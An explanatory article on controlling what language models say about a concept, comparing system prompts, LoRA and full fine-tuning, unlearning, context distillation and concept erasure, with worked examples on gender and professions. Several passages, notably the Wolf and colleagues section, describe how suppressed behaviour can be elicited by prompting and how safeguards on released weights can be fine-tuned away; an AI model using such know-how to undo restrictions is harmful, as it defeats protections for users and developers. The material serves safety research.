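# Prompting and instruction fine-tuning as ways to control what a language model says about a concept

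## What it means to control what a model says about a concept

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). People who build products on these models often want them to leave something out. A bank may want its support assistant to avoid discussing a pending lawsuit. A school may want a chemistry tutor that gives no help with weapons, and a recruiter who sorts CVs by profession may have a legal duty to keep gender out of the sorting. The target concept is what the model should leave out, and the main task is the work it should still do well.

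A developer can control what a model says about a concept in two ways. In-context prompting adds the restriction to the model's input text without changing the model. Instruction fine-tuning trains the restriction into the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its predictions. Either method can make the model worse at its main task, and how much worse is harder to measure than it seems.

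### Training a restriction into the weights

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the network predicts the next token of an existing text, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and this repeats over an enormous text collection, as Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models*. The resulting model is good at continuing text but not especially good at doing what someone asks. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

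Instruction fine-tuning is further training that fixes this. In its supervised stage, developers collect prompts *x* paired with desired responses *y* and adjust the weights Φ to make those responses more probable:

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *y_t* is the response's token at position *t*, and *y_{<t}* stands for the response tokens before it. This is still next-token prediction, on better chosen text. At this stage, training a model not to mention gender means showing it many biographies paired with answers that name only the profession. The formula has no term for the network's internal computation, so a model can learn to leave "female" out of its replies while the pronouns still affect that computation.

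Preference training usually follows. People (or another model) compare two responses to the same prompt, and training shifts the weights towards the preferred one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model to the human rankings and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Recent recipes add a stage that grades answers with a fixed rule. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the three stages in that order. For the gender example, the preferred answer in each pair would be the one without the gender, and a rule could fail any answer that contains it.

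Instruction fine-tuning and the training that follows it use a lot of data and computing, but little compared with pre-training. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion weights, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists about 2.3 million supervised examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Türkoğlu reports that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, took 4.9 units of computing for the supervised stage and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3, the model underneath. The two later stages together therefore took less than two percent as much computing as pre-training, though this leaves out the human labelling.

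Few developers can afford to retrain every weight of a large model for the sake of one restriction. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the shortcut that most of them now use, low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix *W₀* and trains only a correction to it, which it builds as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If *W₀* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is very small. If *d* and *k* are both 12,288, the width of GPT-3, the full matrix has about 151 million entries, while *B* and *A* together have 98,304 when *r* is 4. *B* starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins. For GPT-3, the file a developer saves for each adaptation shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Subtracting *BA* restores the original weights.

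### Writing a restriction into the prompt

Developers usually put a written restriction in the system prompt, a block of instructions that their software places before the user's conversation. The network processes it as more text to continue from. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) put such a prefix before each question, telling the model to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. They use the term "guardrails" for both these prefixes and filters, which check or alter text on its way in or out. Neither changes the model's weights.

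A prompt can also contain exemplars, which are worked examples for the model to imitate. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, distinguishes zero-shot prompts, which have an instruction and no exemplars, from one-shot prompts, which have one exemplar, and few-shot prompts, which typically have 10 to 100. All three are called in-context learning, a slightly misleading name because the model's weights don't change and the effect ends with the prompt. In the gender example, an exemplar would be someone's biography followed by only the answer "dentist".

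Exemplars raised GPT-3's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 64.3% to 71.2%, according to Türkoğlu. GPT-3's developers left open whether exemplars taught the model new tasks or helped it recognise tasks from pre-training. The difference could matter for suppression, because the web contains many texts in which someone names a profession, but presumably fewer in which someone deliberately pretends not to know something.

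Prompting and fine-tuning also depend on each other. A system prompt works as well as it does because earlier fine-tuning has made the model responsive to instructions, and some effects of fine-tuning appear only when the model is prompted for them. InstructGPT produced fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when prompted to use respectful language, but Türkoğlu notes that this advantage disappeared without that instruction.

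### Not mentioning, not revealing, not using

Researchers tend to use one term for several aims. *MPSelectTune* (Nag, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept unlearning" both for keeping gender out of profession prediction and for removing knowledge about biological weapons. These aims differ from each other, and neither is the same as getting a model to avoid a topic.

Whether a model mentions a topic depends on the words in its output. The bank's assistant meets the aim of not mentioning the lawsuit if none of its replies refers to it, which anyone with the transcripts can check.

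Whether a model reveals knowledge depends on what a user can extract from it. Suppose a pupil asks the chemistry tutor how to make a nerve agent, and it replies that it can't help with nerve agents. The reply mentions the topic but doesn't reveal how to make one. Conversely, a tutor that supplies the recipe for "the compound you asked about" reveals that knowledge without ever printing the agent's name.

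Not using an attribute means making decisions that don't depend on it. The recruiter's sorter prints only "nurse" or "surgeon", so its output never mentions gender, but it could still label female surgeons as nurses more often than male surgeons. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, found a similar pattern in text classifiers older than today's language models. When they deleted first names and pronouns from online biographies, the gaps between the shares of men and women labelled correctly shrank but did not close.

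A model can also mention an attribute without using it. For example, a sorter might print "surgeon, female" but derive "surgeon" entirely from the work history. Reading single answers can't show whether a model uses an attribute. A researcher has to compare error rates between groups, or change only the attribute in the text and check whether the decision changes.

Here, suppression means only that the target concept is absent from the output, regardless of what remains inside the model. Unlearning in the strict sense also requires removing the concept's influence on the weights.

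### One biography, two accuracies

De-Arteaga and colleagues give a made-up biography of Nancy Lee, a registered nurse who graduated from Lehigh University and has experience in weight loss surgery and diabetes. A model given the biography without its opening sentence, which states her job, should answer "nurse" without revealing that she is a woman.

Nag and colleagues measure this by asking for both labels in a single prompt, in the format "profession, gender". Main-task accuracy is the share of biographies for which the model gets the profession right, and higher is better. Concept accuracy is the share for which it gets the gender right, and a value near chance counts as suppression. Because the prompt openly asks for the gender, concept accuracy most directly measures whether the model reveals it. It is much weaker evidence of whether the model uses gender, since a model might answer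 the gender question at random and still rely on "she" when it picks "nurse".

Chance level is the accuracy of guessing. With two genders in equal numbers, it is 50%. With the 28 professions in this dataset, it is 1 in 28, or about 3.6%, but only if the professions are equally common. In the full collection of De-Arteaga and colleagues, almost 30% of the people are professors, so a program that always answers "professor" would score almost 30%. The target for gender is 50% because a concept accuracy well below chance is no better than one well above it. If a model always gets the gender wrong, its answers still reveal it, since a user can simply swap them.

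The training data divides the same way. The forget set holds the data whose influence should be removed, here biographies paired with gender labels. The retain set holds the data on which the model should keep performing well, here biographies paired with professions. Nancy Lee's biography is in both sets, labeled "female" in one and "nurse" in the other. This overlap makes an attribute like gender harder to handle than a book series. With a book series, a developer can identify the documents to forget, but nobody can delete the gendered biographies and keep the professional ones, because they are the same texts.

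A model's results can be plotted with concept accuracy on the horizontal axis and main-task accuracy on the vertical axis. An untouched model sits near the top right corner. Nag and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, at 89.5% on professions and 93.4% on gender, averaged over twelve prompt types that differ in how many exemplars they include and how those are chosen. (The biographies in their sample prompt still name the profession, so a good part of that 89.5% may come from reading rather than inference.) The ideal model would score 100% on professions and 50% on gender, which puts it at the top of the chart, halfway across. A useless model that guesses at both sits directly below it, near the bottom. The two have the same concept accuracy, so any claim of successful suppression needs both numbers. A good method lowers the untouched model's concept accuracy to 50% without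 lowering its main-task accuracy.

Neither number measures damage to the model's other abilities. Training that separates "nurse" from "female" might also worsen the model's arithmetic or its grasp of law, which testing on biographies would not reveal. Researchers therefore add a test unrelated to either label, commonly MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) because existing tests mostly did not cover the specialised knowledge that models pick up in pre-training. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D and takes the highest as its answer, so the model need not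 write anything.

GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert level at roughly 89.8%, partly by educated guess. Leading models now exceed 90%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so MMLU no longer separates the best models well. It can still be used to check an intervention for side effects, because that check compares the same model before and after. Llama-2-7B also starts at 43.9%, and a clear drop after training would suggest that the training had unintentionally damaged other abilities.

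MMLU covers a wide range of subjects but not of output types. Türkoğlu describes a case in which training on selected conversations raised a model's dialogue scores but barely changed its MMLU score. A decline in conversational quality can also leave the MMLU score almost unchanged. A stable score is therefore decent evidence that a model has kept its factual knowledge, but rather weak evidence that its longer answers are as good as before.

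### What each route asks of a developer

| | Prompting | LoRA fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone who can send the model text | Holders of the weights, or customers of a provider that offers fine-tuning | The same people, with much more hardware |
| Main cost | Extra tokens in every request | Training examples and some hours of computing | Training examples, and memory to update every weight |
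| How to reverse it | Delete the text | Subtract or detach the correction | Reload a saved copy of the old weights |
| After release of the weights | Stays behind | Goes along if the developer merges it into the weights | Goes along |

Fine-tuning a small model takes modest compute. Nag and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA on 8,400 biographies in about 4.7 hours on a single graphics processor. Hu and colleagues needed far more memory to fine-tune GPT-3, 350 gigabytes of graphics memory with LoRA and 1.2 terabytes without it. Somebody also has to produce the training examples, and this may take longer than the training if the target is vague, such as "the lawsuit and anything related to it". A prompt takes a few minutes to write, though getting it right sometimes takes days. Its exemplars also take up space in every request, which leaves less room for the user's own text.

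LoRA's reversibility seems to be an advantage only until the developer releases the weights. If the developer publishes the correction as a separate file, the recipient can choose not to load it. Merging the correction into the weights removes that option, but the recipient can still fine-tune the model to reverse it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove and that nobody can recall a model after release. Thaker and colleagues point out that if an earlier version is already public, unlearning in a later one may not help, because the data stays available in the old weights.

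They also dispute the assumption that fine-tuning is more robust. In their reading of work up to 2024, fine-tuning had proved a brittle way to make a model forget, and nobody had shown conclusively that it resisted recovery of the forgotten data better than prompts or filters did. When users can reach a model only through a company's servers, they see its outputs but not its weights, so a prompt or filter that produces the right outputs may be enough.

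## What theory says each route can and cannot do

Testing a restriction covers only the prompts that someone thought to try. Theoretical results can cover every possible prompt, but only for models that are simpler or more regular than the ones people use.

Let θ stand for a model's weights (the Φ of the fine-tuning formula), and let p(y | x; θ) be the probability that the model gives reply *y* to input *x*. The two routes change different parts of this expression:

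$$\text{prompting: } p(y \mid c, x; \theta) \qquad\qquad \text{fine-tuning: } p(y \mid x; \theta')$$

Prompting adds a text *c* to the model's input and leaves the weights θ fixed, which statisticians call conditioning, while fine-tuning changes the weights to θ′. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, points out that the same text has different effects on the two routes. If a bank fine-tunes a model on its confidentiality policy, the model assigns a higher probability to text that looks like confidentiality policies, and it may start writing them. If the bank puts the policy in the prompt instead, the model predicts what comes after such a policy, which is more likely to be text from an assistant that follows it.

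### Exemplars as evidence

Why does conditioning on a few exemplars change a model's behaviour at all, when nobody trained it to learn from exemplars? Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model works out what kind of document it is in. Pre-training rewards this, because the best guess at the next sentence depends on whether the text is a recipe or a biography. Let *k* be the kind of document (they call it a latent concept, which has nothing to do with the target concept). Then

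$$p(y \mid c, x) = \sum_k p(y \mid k, c, x)\; p(k \mid c, x)$$

The model's prediction is an average over kinds of document, and the prompt shifts the average towards the kinds that fit it. "An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" gives the example of a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". Hardly any web pages are written like this, but biographies usually go from a name to a nationality, so a model that recognises the pattern will predict "Polish".

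Suppose that one profile in a thousand gives only a profession and the rest also give a gender, and that each exemplar in the prompt is four times as likely in a profession-only profile as in one that also gives a gender. The odds of a profession-only profile start at about 1 to 1,000. Each exemplar multiplies them by four, so they are about even after five exemplars and better than 1,000 to 1 after ten. If profession-only profiles had never occurred in training, the odds would start at zero and no number of exemplars would raise them.

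Xie and colleagues proved that a network's predictions become as good as possible with enough exemplars, under four conditions. The pre-training documents must come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple generators that step through hidden states and emit a token at each one. The network must fit those documents perfectly. The prompt must follow a kind of pattern the network saw in them, and each exemplar must carry enough information about that pattern to outweigh the confusion caused by the unnatural jumps between exemplars. Web text is not a mixture of hidden Markov models, so the proof shows that the mechanism can work but does not establish that large models use it.

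Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on synthetic text of this sort. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the exemplars, and this effect depended on the text having hidden kinds. Larger networks learned better from exemplars than smaller ones, even when their pre-training loss was the same. The theory can't explain this difference because it assumes every network fits perfectly. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) lists several later papers that keep the Bayesian account but relax its assumptions.

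Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, used the same account to ask when a perfect prompt exists. They trained small networks to predict flips of coins with random biases, then tried to adapt them to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt can do this, because after a suitable run of flips the network predicts as if the coin has that bias. They then tried a target in which half the sequences came from a 20% coin and half from an 80% coin, and found no optimal prompt. An optimal prompt would have to make the network give equal probability to those two biases and none to any other. But a long run of flips concentrates the probability on a single bias, and if the run is an even mix of heads and tails, that bias is 50%. Fine-tuning the weights could solve this task.

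Evidence can therefore narrow the range of behaviours to which a model already assigns some probability, which is mostly what a restriction requires. "Answer with the profession only" calls for a behaviour that an instruction-tuned model has surely seen in training. Answering as if it had never been trained on a book it has learned well is a more unusual task, though Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say which tasks count as new for the largest models.

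### What a prefix does to attention

The Bayesian account treats the network as a black box. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, looked at its wiring, in particular at attention, the operation through which a transformer (the standard design for language models) moves information between tokens. At each token *i*, an attention head computes a score *s_ij* for every token *j* it can see, turns the scores into shares that sum to one, and outputs an average *t_i* of the tokens' vectors, weighted by those shares:

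$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}$$

Now put one extra token, numbered 0, at the front. In the first layer the other tokens' scores don't change, because they depend only on those tokens and on the weights. The extra token adds a term to the denominator and contributes its own vector *v₀* to the average:

$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij}\,(1 - A'_{i0}) \qquad\qquad t'_i = A'_{i0}\, v_0 + (1 - A'_{i0})\, t_i$$

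An extra token in front of the text shrinks every other token's share of attention by the same factor. Suppose an attention head processing a biography gives 60% of its attention to "she", 30% to "surgery" and 10% to the rest. If an instruction in front takes half of the attention, "she" drops to 30% and "surgery" to 15%, but "she" still gets twice as much as "surgery". The head's output moves towards a vector that doesn't depend on the biography. A longer prefix adds more such vectors to the mix, but it can't change the ratio either. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the weights that produce the attention scores.

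Petrov and colleagues tested the implications of this theory on very small transformers. They used prefix-tuning, which trains vectors placed before the input at every layer and is therefore more powerful than any written prompt. A network that sorted digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy reached 0% on descending order with prefix-tuning and 85% with full fine-tuning. When a network had been trained equally on ascending sorting, descending sorting, adding one and adding two, a prefix could make it do any of the four with at least 90% accuracy.

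Prefixes could also combine skills. In a deeper network, a prefix reached 93% on sorting and then adding one, a combination absent from pre-training. But a prefix reached only 1% on counting how often each digit occurs, which needs a different skill. The number of trainable values doesn't explain this failure, because in a related test LoRA reached 92% on the counting task with the same number of trainable values as a prefix that scored 0%.

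The proof covers only a single attention layer, so it doesn't show that no prompt can make a model ignore "she". The vector that the prefix adds in the first layer becomes part of the input to the second, where it can change how tokens attend to each other. Petrov and colleagues show that this effect has a restricted form (each new term in the attention score depends on one of the two tokens, not on both together), but restricted effects can still change a lot in a model with dozens of layers. They leave open how far the limits apply to large models and whether an instruction placed after the text is more powerful than one placed before it.

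Other results seem to contradict theirs. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) summarises a proof that a transformer with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) obtained a similar result for a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights. Their result covers all functions that meet a mild smoothness condition.

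Both results rely on soft prompts or prefixes, which consist of freely chosen vectors, whereas a chat user can only send tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The universality proof also relies on choosing the network's weights, and such a network can work roughly like a lookup table that the prefix fills in.

A vocabulary of *V* tokens allows only *V* one-token written prompts, but there are *Vⱽ* ways to assign a one-token answer to every one-token question, so one-token prompts cannot produce most of these assignments. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended this limit to longer prompts in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. They proved that for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can be prompted to produce every possible set of answers if the prompt's length may grow only polynomially with that of the answers. Finding the best written prompt is also NP-hard,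 meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

A prompt can be too short or too long. According to Yu and colleagues, a prompt much shorter than the task rarely helps a model that fails without it, while one much longer than the task tends to dominate, so the model gives the same answer to every question of the same length that ends in the same token. They recommend a prompt length roughly proportional to that of the answers. Their experiments are minimal, and a developer who writes "don't discuss the lawsuit" is relying on a skill the model already has. The warning about long prompts is probably more relevant to that developer, since developers tend to add to system prompts after each incident.

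### Training towards an answer and away from one

Fine-tuning has none of these limits on what it can express. Its difficulty is changing one thing without changing others. Written as a loss to minimise and averaged over *N* examples, the supervised fine-tuning formula becomes cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i; \theta)$$

The fine-tuning loss is a sum over the desired replies. A reply with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to it, one with probability 0.9 adds 0.11, and a certain one adds nothing. Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. When a desired token has probability *p*, raising its score lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − *p*, so the updates shrink as the model learns and training settles down.

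Gradient ascent runs this in reverse on the forget set. If the model should forget that Nancy Lee is female, ascent changes the weights to raise the loss on "female". The formula is the same with the sign flipped, so the push still has strength 1 − *p*, but it now gets stronger as training continues because ascent lowers *p*. Cutting the probability of "female" from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the loss by 0.69, and cutting it from 0.0002 to 0.0001 raises the loss by the same amount, although no user would notice the second change. The loss has no maximum, so ascent continues until the developer stops it.

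The damage spreads because the matrices that produce the score for "female" also help produce every other score, and each further push on that word shifts these shared weights a little. This is worse if the forget set consists of passages from a novel, because most of its tokens are words like "the" and "said", and ascent lowers their probability too. The algebra shows that nothing in the loss will prevent this, but not how many steps it takes before the model's other text suffers.

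Ascent also does not specify what the model should say instead. As the score for "female" falls, the scores of the other tokens rise in proportion to the probability they already had, so the token that gains most may well be "woman". Preference training against a topic avoids this problem because each pair includes an answer to move towards.

A common repair adds a term for the retain set, with a number λ that sets the balance:

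$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

Adding the retain loss pulls the model back towards good performance on the retain set, but the total loss still has no lower bound, because a large enough rise in the forget loss can outweigh any damage to the retain loss. Developers can stop training early or replace the forget term with one that has a lower bound. For example, if *p* is the probability of the unwanted token, minimising −log(1 − *p*) pushes that token's score down with strength *p*, so the push shrinks to zero as *p* does.

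### Training the prompt's effect into the weights

Context distillation combines the two routes. The developer writes a restriction as a prompt, then trains the model to behave as though the prompt were still there when it has been removed. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* introduced the method partly because a long prompt takes up space in every request. Ordinary distillation trains a small student network to imitate a larger teacher, but in context distillation the teacher and student start out as the same model and differ only in the text they see (*Learning by Distilling Context*, 2022).

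The objective uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when *P* and *Q* are identical and positive otherwise. With *P* as the teacher and *Q* as the student, training minimises

$$\min_{\theta'} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\, p(\cdot \mid c, x; \theta) \;\|\; p(\cdot \mid x; \theta') \,\big) \Big]$$

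where 𝔼 is the average over inputs *x*. Nobody can sum over all possible replies, so *Prompt Baking* (2024) samples replies from the prompted model and adds up the divergence token by token along each of them. Unlike gradient ascent, this has a natural end point at zero. It also gives the student a full distribution to match at every token, so the developer doesn't have to write any desired responses.

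*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) and *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) swap the two distributions. The student writes the reply without the prompt and is penalised at each token for departing from the prompted teacher's predictions. This reverse divergence makes the student concentrate on replies that are likely under the teacher and neglect the rare ones.

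Replacing the forward divergence with the reverse one ought to suit suppression. Suppose the prompted teacher gives "female" a probability of 0.001, the student gives it 0.2, and both give the remaining probability to "nurse". The forward divergence is then 0.22 and the reverse is 0.88. The reverse is larger because it weights each word by the student's probability, whereas the forward divergence weights it by the teacher's, which is almost zero for "female".

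Neither version can make the student better than the prompted model it copies. If the prompted model reveals the lawsuit in one conversation out of fifty, a perfect student will do the same. The objective also covers only the inputs in the training data, so a student may match the prompted model on ordinary customer questions but behave quite differently when someone asks about the lawsuit in an unusual way.

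### Any remaining share can grow back

Most training reduces a behaviour without eliminating it, and Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain conditions the remainder is enough to bring it back. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an unwanted part and a wanted part:

$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1 - \alpha) P_{+}$$

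Here α is the share of the unwanted part before any prompt. For the chemistry tutor, P₋ would be a source of text that explains how to make weapons, and P₊ a source of text that doesn't. The theorem assumes that α is above zero, that P₋ stays unwanted on average whatever text comes before it, and that the two parts are distinguishable, meaning text typical of P₋ keeps providing evidence, sentence after sentence, that it came from P₋.

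Under these assumptions, some prompt exists that makes the whole model behave almost like P₋. Each sentence in the prompt that is typical of the unwanted part multiplies the odds in that part's favour, so enough of them make it dominate, however small its initial share α. A prompt length that grows with the logarithm of 1/α is enough, so making the unwanted part a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed amount to that length.

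A system prompt gives limited protection. With some further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues show that the prompt length sufficient to elicit unwanted behavior grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt. Sampling several replies and keeping the best one adds to that length an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of replies. All of these methods make unwanted behavior harder to elicit, but not impossible.

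Nobody can separate a trained network into P₋ and P₊, so Wolf and colleagues tested the theory using a stand-in, a copy of Llama 2 13B chat that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. The original model drifted towards the copy's behaviour at about the rate that the theory predicts. They also found that the two kinds of behaviour were about five times as distinguishable after reinforcement learning from human feedback as in the purely pre-trained model. From this result, they conjecture that such training makes unwanted behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

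The theorem's weakest step is probably the inference that a model which gives a behavior some probability must contain a component that produces it. Language models give every token a probability above zero, so no finite amount of training makes any sentence strictly impossible. But an occasional sentence about weapons doesn't require a component that can keep explaining them coherently. A model that had really lost the knowledge could still produce such a sentence by chance, and no prompt could make it continue correctly unless the prompt itself supplied the chemistry. The theorem therefore applies mainly to suppression that leaves the knowledge in place. It also describes only the model, so it doesn't cover a filter that checks finished replies or a short enough cap on prompt length.

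Concept accuracy near chance applies only to the prompts tested. It is an average over ordinary questions, whereas Wolf and colleagues' result is about the worst prompt anyone could write.

### When the right answer gives the attribute away

Attributes such as gender face a further limit, which needs no adversary and applies to prompting and fine-tuning alike. Take a sorter that labels 1,000 people as nurses or surgeons:

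| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Surgeons | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

Suppose the sorter gets every profession right and, when asked about gender, answers at random. Its main-task accuracy is 100% and its concept accuracy is 50%, the ideal result on the chart of the two accuracies. But an observer who sees only the profession labels can guess "woman" for each nurse and "man" for each surgeon, which is correct for 450 + 400 people, or 85%. Without the labels, the best guess is "woman" every time, which is correct for 55%. The model can't prevent this by refusing to discuss gender, because the correct profession labels still give information about it.

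To prevent it, the labels would have to be independent of gender, so that the sorter calls the same share of women and of men nurses. This condition has the name demographic parity. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved what it costs for any task with two possible labels. The base rate of a group is the share of its members who really are nurses, here 450/550 = 81.8% for women and 50/450 = 11.1% for men. If the labels are independent of gender, then

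$$\text{error rate}_{\text{women}} + \text{error rate}_{\text{men}} \;\geq\; |0.818 - 0.111| = 0.707$$

Suppose the sorter labels the same share, *q*, of each group as nurses. The true share is 81.8% among women and 11.1% among men, so the sorter must mislabel at least |0.818 − *q*| of the women and |*q* − 0.111| of the men. Whatever *q* is, these two distances add up to at least the gap between the base rates.

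In this example, a sorter whose labels are independent of gender can be at most 68.2% accurate overall. It reaches that accuracy by labelling every woman correctly and labelling about 318 male surgeons as nurses, so it needs information about each person's gender to make its labels independent of gender. If its only input were the person's true profession, it could achieve independence only by disregarding profession too, and it would be right half the time.

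Partial suppression costs less. Zhao and Gordon also show that if the shares of women and men labelled as nurses differ by some gap, the bound on the summed error rates falls by that gap. One can turn this round to ask how much an accurate sorter must reveal. If *S* is the sum of the two error rates, an observer's accuracy at guessing gender from the labels, averaged over women and men, is at least

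$$\frac{1 + 0.707 - S}{2}$$

A sorter that mislabels 10% of women and 10% of men has *S* = 0.2, so the observer is still right at least 75% of the time.

On real data, the loss of accuracy can be smaller than the bound might suggest. Zhao and Gordon trained a small network to predict from US census records whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. They added an adversary, a second network trained to predict gender from the first one's internal features, and trained the first network to make those predictions fail. At a moderate setting, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners fell from 18.9 to 3.2 percentage points, while the overall error rose only from 15.7% to 16.6%. The strongest setting raised the error to 20.1% but narrowed the gap only slightly more, to 2.8 points. The base rates differed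 far less here than in the nurse example, and the network trained without an adversary already made many errors, which could be redistributed to narrow the gap.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) addresses the same conflict inside the network. Removing the directions that encode gender in a model's internal vectors can also remove information about professions, because the two are correlated. The paper's method, SPLICE, removes all the information a linear classifier could use to predict gender, while preserving the vectors' covariance with the profession label (how much the two vary together).

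Protecting information about profession while deleting gender directions helps when the model's later layers stay unchanged. But if someone trains a new linear classifier on the altered vectors, without a penalty on large weights, its predictions are provably the same whether or not the method includes this protection. The accuracy lost in that case depends only on which directions the method deletes, and its purpose is to delete the gender directions.

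The limit disappears when the base rates are equal. If half of the nurses and half of the surgeons were women, no one could infer gender from perfect labels. The limit also doesn't apply to weaker definitions of suppression. A recruiter may only require that the sorter treat women and men alike among people who really are surgeons. A perfect sorter meets that requirement at any base rate, even if differences in how many women work in each profession let an observer guess gender from its labels. For a body of knowledge, a similar limit depends on how much of it the main task needs. A tutor can forget nerve agents and still teach titration well, but it needs some of the same chemistry to answer questions about how pesticides act on the nervous system.

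## Experiments that hide an attribute while keeping a classification task

Before they had chatbots to test, researchers reported main-task accuracy and concept accuracy side by side for models like BERT. BERT is an early Google language model that turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. One classifier performs the main task, predicting a person's profession from the vector of their biography. A second classifier, the linear probe, tries to predict the concept, here the person's gender, from a weighted sum of the same numbers. Concept erasure edits the vectors so that the probe fails while the profession classifier keeps working.

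### Erasing gender from vectors

RLACE, a method that Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2022, runs this as a contest. One side deletes directions from the vectors, and the other trains a linear probe to find gender in what is left. *LEACE* (2023) replaced the contest with a formula. It rests on a proof that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if, and only if, the groups have the same average vector:

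$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \text{female}] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid \text{male}]$$

Here *X* is the vector of a biography. A linear probe's average score over a group equals its score at the group's average vector, so when the groups have the same average vector, the probe gives them the same average score. LEACE makes the smallest edit to the vectors that makes the group averages equal. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, deletes what correlates with gender, and undoes the rescaling.

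On the biographies in Bias in Bios, this edit brought linear probes for gender down to chance and lowered the profession classifier's accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. RLACE came close to the same result but took about a hundred times as long. The gap between the classifier's accuracy for women and for men, taken as a root mean square over professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again, to 0.158. The classifier's errors can therefore still differ by gender when a linear probe scores at chance.

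The guarantee also covers only linear probes. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, note that a nonlinear probe can readily recover gender after a linear edit. Their method trains a network to compress each vector into a code that is independent of gender but lets a second network rebuild the original vector when given the gender. They prove that this removes everything about gender and nothing else if training succeeds perfectly and the information worth keeping is already independent of gender. Profession isn't independent of gender, and they concede that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible in that case.

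Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, had a more basic objection. Methods like these rely on a probe to locate the concept, and the probe may pick up something else. Take four people and two features, where a positive gender feature means female and a positive profession feature means nurse:

| | Gender feature | Profession feature | Sum | Difference |
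|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Male surgeon | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Female surgeon | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Male nurse | −3 | 1 | −2 | −4 |

The gender feature alone separates women from men perfectly. But classifiers tend to learn the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example. A probe that uses only the gender feature has a margin of 1, while one that sums the gender and profession features has a margin of 2/√2, or about 1.41. Training therefore tends to produce the second probe, even though including profession doesn't improve accuracy.

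INLP, an older erasure method, then deletes the direction that the probe used, leaving only the difference between the two features. The female nurse and the male surgeon now have identical representations, so no classifier can tell their professions apart, but the sign of the difference still reveals the gender of the other two. INLP repeats this step with a new probe each time, and Kumar and colleagues prove that enough repetitions can erase the whole vector.

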